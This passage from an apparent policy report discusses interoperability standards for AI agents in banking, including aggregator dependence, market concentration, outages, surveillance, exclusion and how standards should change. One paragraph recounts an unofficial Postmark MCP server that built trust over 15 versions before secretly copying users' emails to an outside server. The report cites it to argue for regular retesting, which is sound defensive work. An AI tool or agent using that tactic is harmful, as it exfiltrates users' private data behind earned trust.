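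Sharma, de Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Agentic AI Needs Interoperability Across Ecosystems*, doubt that translation can work for long. Translators break when protocols change, and attackers have exploited similar connectors between blockchains. The number of translators needed to link every pair of protocols also grows quickly, from ten for five protocols to 45 for ten. The researchers instead propose minimal standards based on ordinary web technology. They adapted three agent protocols with about 200 lines of code each. In a test with two of them, the changes added one to three milliseconds to a request, while the AI model took 3.3 seconds to answer.

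That is good evidence that a small common standard can be easy to adopt. But this one lets agents describe what they need in everyday language and doesn't define a record of who authorised a payment, so an overseer would have to add one. It seems sensible to let agents translate product descriptions and account data, whose formats vary most, and to standardise the credentials and identifiers that translation can break.

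### Aggregators, small firms and large AI companies

Even if agents free customers from their banks, customers may become dependent on the agents. DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) says that agents could be the "glue" between different services or could tie an organisation to one provider's infrastructure.

Open banking shows how intermediaries can gain power even under open standards. App developers rely on data aggregators such as Plaid and Tink to connect to banks, which makes the aggregators hard to avoid. In 2020 Visa agreed to buy Plaid for $5.3 billion. The US Justice Department sued to stop the purchase, arguing that Plaid was a likely competitor in online payments. The companies dropped the deal in January 2021, and Visa later bought Tink.

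Competing AI companies now use the same aggregator, Plaid. Meta's Muse and Perplexity's European financial assistant connect to accounts through it, and so does the feature OpenAI launched for American users in May 2026, according to Mills. A customer could switch between these assistants and still depend on Plaid, and a failure at Plaid could affect all three.

Mills compares three ways of connecting AI platforms with financial firms: direct deals, private gateways and open standards. Direct deals are quick to arrange but cover only some firms. Gateways reach more of the market, but their owners decide on fees, ranking and who may take part. Open standards are the most neutral, though they may develop slowly.

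A common standard might weaken aggregators by making it easier for operators to connect directly to banks, but expensive conditions would strengthen them. If audits, certificates and security tests cost each operator £200,000 a year, an operator with a million customers would pay 20p per customer and one with 10,000 would pay £20. The smaller firm would probably connect through an aggregator or sell itself to a larger rival. Small firms already seem to be behind on AI. Mills cites an FCA survey in which 95% of large financial advice firms were using AI in the advice process or considering it, against 48% of small ones, though cost may not be the only reason.

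Large AI companies have a further advantage that no technical standard removes. *Fueling Concentration* (Agranat and Gal, 2025) argues that an agent combines its users' bargaining power. Suppose one savings agent has five million users with £10,000 each and a rival has 50,000. The larger agent can offer a bank £50 billion in deposits and ask for an extra 0.2 percentage points of interest, worth £20 a year to each customer. The rival can offer only £500 million and may get nothing extra. Customers then have good reason to choose the larger agent, which strengthens its position in the next negotiation.

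The argument is theoretical, and Agranat and Gal acknowledge that a powerful agent can help customers against powerful sellers. They worry that the agent's owner will eventually keep the benefit. They also doubt that competition law would catch the problem early, because an agent acting for 25% of a retailer's customers could press that retailer for better terms while staying well below the usual threshold for a monopoly. UK Finance's *Agentic AI and Regulatory Challenges* (2025) raises a similar concern about a few firms holding market power, and says financial firms may struggle to influence big technology suppliers through contracts.

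An agent of that size could also cause problems unintentionally. If it changed its preferred bank, £50 billion might leave the old one within hours. Respondents told Mills that such rapid switching could make banks more fragile, and he adds that it could raise the cost of loans.

### Outages, attacks, surveillance and exclusion

A central service adds another point of failure. If a payment needs both the operator and the bank to be working, and each is available 99.9% of the time and fails independently, the agent will be unable to make payments for about 1 hour 26 minutes in a 30-day month. Adding a central status check with the same reliability raises that to about 2 hours 10 minutes. The extra downtime is especially disruptive because it stops every agent at every bank at once. Banks could fall back on a stored copy of the register, but it might miss a recent withdrawal.

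An attacker who controlled the register could add a false operator that every bank was legally bound to accept. A similar attack happened in 2011, when intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued website certificates, created hundreds of false ones. Someone used a false Google certificate to spy on people in Iran. Browser makers stopped trusting all DigiNotar certificates, which disrupted Dutch government websites, and the company soon went bankrupt. Major browser makers now expect issuers to record new certificates in public logs, where a website's owner can spot a false one. New entries in a register of agent operators could be logged the same way, since they would be public in any case.

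The register would reveal little about customers, but the operator of a service that checked every permission would see when and where each agent acted. A regular payment to a clinic or a trade union could reveal a medical condition or union membership that the customer had kept private. Police or tax officials might ask for records that the operator kept only to stop faulty agents. One remedy is for each bank to download the full list of withdrawn permissions and search it privately, so that the operator never learns which permission the bank is checking. The bank would have to update its copy often.

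Whoever controls admission can also exclude people who have not broken any law. In December 2010, Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped processing donations to WikiLeaks, although no court had ordered them to. Iceland's Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that a local payment company had to resume processing them. Boulos (2025) argues that online platforms already block AI agents arbitrarily, and that this threatens liberty as well as consumer choice.

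A mandate could limit such refusals by requiring banks and shops to admit any agent that meets published conditions. But the conditions can also exclude people. If only licensed agents may connect, someone who writes a simple program to check their own balance needs official permission to automate a task they can do by hand. Companies could also use the conditions against rivals, for example by voting for a certification test that suits their own software. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) warns that infrastructure companies benefit from being the chokepoint, so a regulator should be wary when one of them offers to run the system for free. Published criteria, written reasons for refusals and a quick appeal would make unfair exclusion harder.

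### Safeguards for changing a standard

The regulator could give each version of the standard an end date from the start. If banks had to accept version 2 from January 2028 and could drop version 1 a year later, every firm would know when the others were going to move. That would remove the uncertainty that kept the ten banks waiting. During the overlap, however, an attacker could choose whichever version was weaker. A shorter overlap would end that risk sooner but be harder on small firms. The regulator would also need an emergency power to end a version early if researchers found a serious flaw.

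Accepting more than one protocol would keep an alternative in working order. The cost depends on who has to support both. With nine banks, 50 operators and one protocol, the industry builds 59 connections. With two protocols, the total rises to 68 if every bank must support both and each operator picks one, or to 109 if every operator must support both and each bank picks one. The duty should therefore fall on the banks, which are fewer and larger. Both protocols would need to use the same identifiers, or investigators could not match logs from one with logs from the other.

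Conformance tests would show whether a firm had implemented the standard correctly. They could also become a barrier to entry, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest free, automated tools for checking and certifying MCP servers, much as free certificates helped spread encryption. Passing a test once doesn't guarantee later behaviour. Bucknall and colleagues describe an unofficial MCP server for the email service Postmark that built trust over 15 versions before a new version secretly copied users' emails to an outside server. Regular retesting would catch some harmful changes like this, but a test of message formats would not show whether an agent makes good decisions.

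Portable permissions would let customers take their instructions and limits to a new operator. *Beyond Provenance* (2026) uses an economic model to explain why no established company offers this portability voluntarily, which suggests the law would have to require it. In a separate model, *Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms* (2026) finds that portability can encourage developers to invest in a platform, because they could take their agents' track records elsewhere. Portability also has drawbacks, such as leaked information and the work of verifying what is transferred.

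The customer's trust doesn't transfer automatically. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) warns that a move can place an agent in a less secure system, so whoever moves it must keep the old permissions and logging or change them deliberately. The savings customer's new operator could import the £300 monthly limit, but the bank should ask the customer to approve it again and cancel the old permission at the same time. Otherwise two agents could each move £300 a month. The customer should also be able to leave private conversations behind.

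Separating the standard-setter from its main users would make it harder for a few companies to block changes. For example, at the IETF, which maintains many of the internet's protocols, a committee of ten randomly selected contributors, who serve for a year, appoints the leaders. A petition from 20 eligible participants can start the process of removing a leader. Even so, the most influential 10% of contributors wrote 32% to 42% of the IETF's draft standards in the 2010s, and technology companies pay staff to take part full time. An agent standards body could reserve seats for small firms and consumer groups and pay their expenses. It would still need engineers from the large companies, because they know how the systems work.

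Periodic reviews could catch problems that the other safeguards miss, provided the reviewers also look at agents outside the standard. If operators went back to logging in with customers' passwords, every bank could pass its conformance tests while the standard covered less and less of what agents did. A rule that the standard lapses unless the regulator renews it would prevent a poor one from staying in force through neglect. But firms might hesitate to build around a standard that could lapse at the next review, so the regulator would have to promise to keep it running for a reasonable period, perhaps two years, after any decision not to renew.
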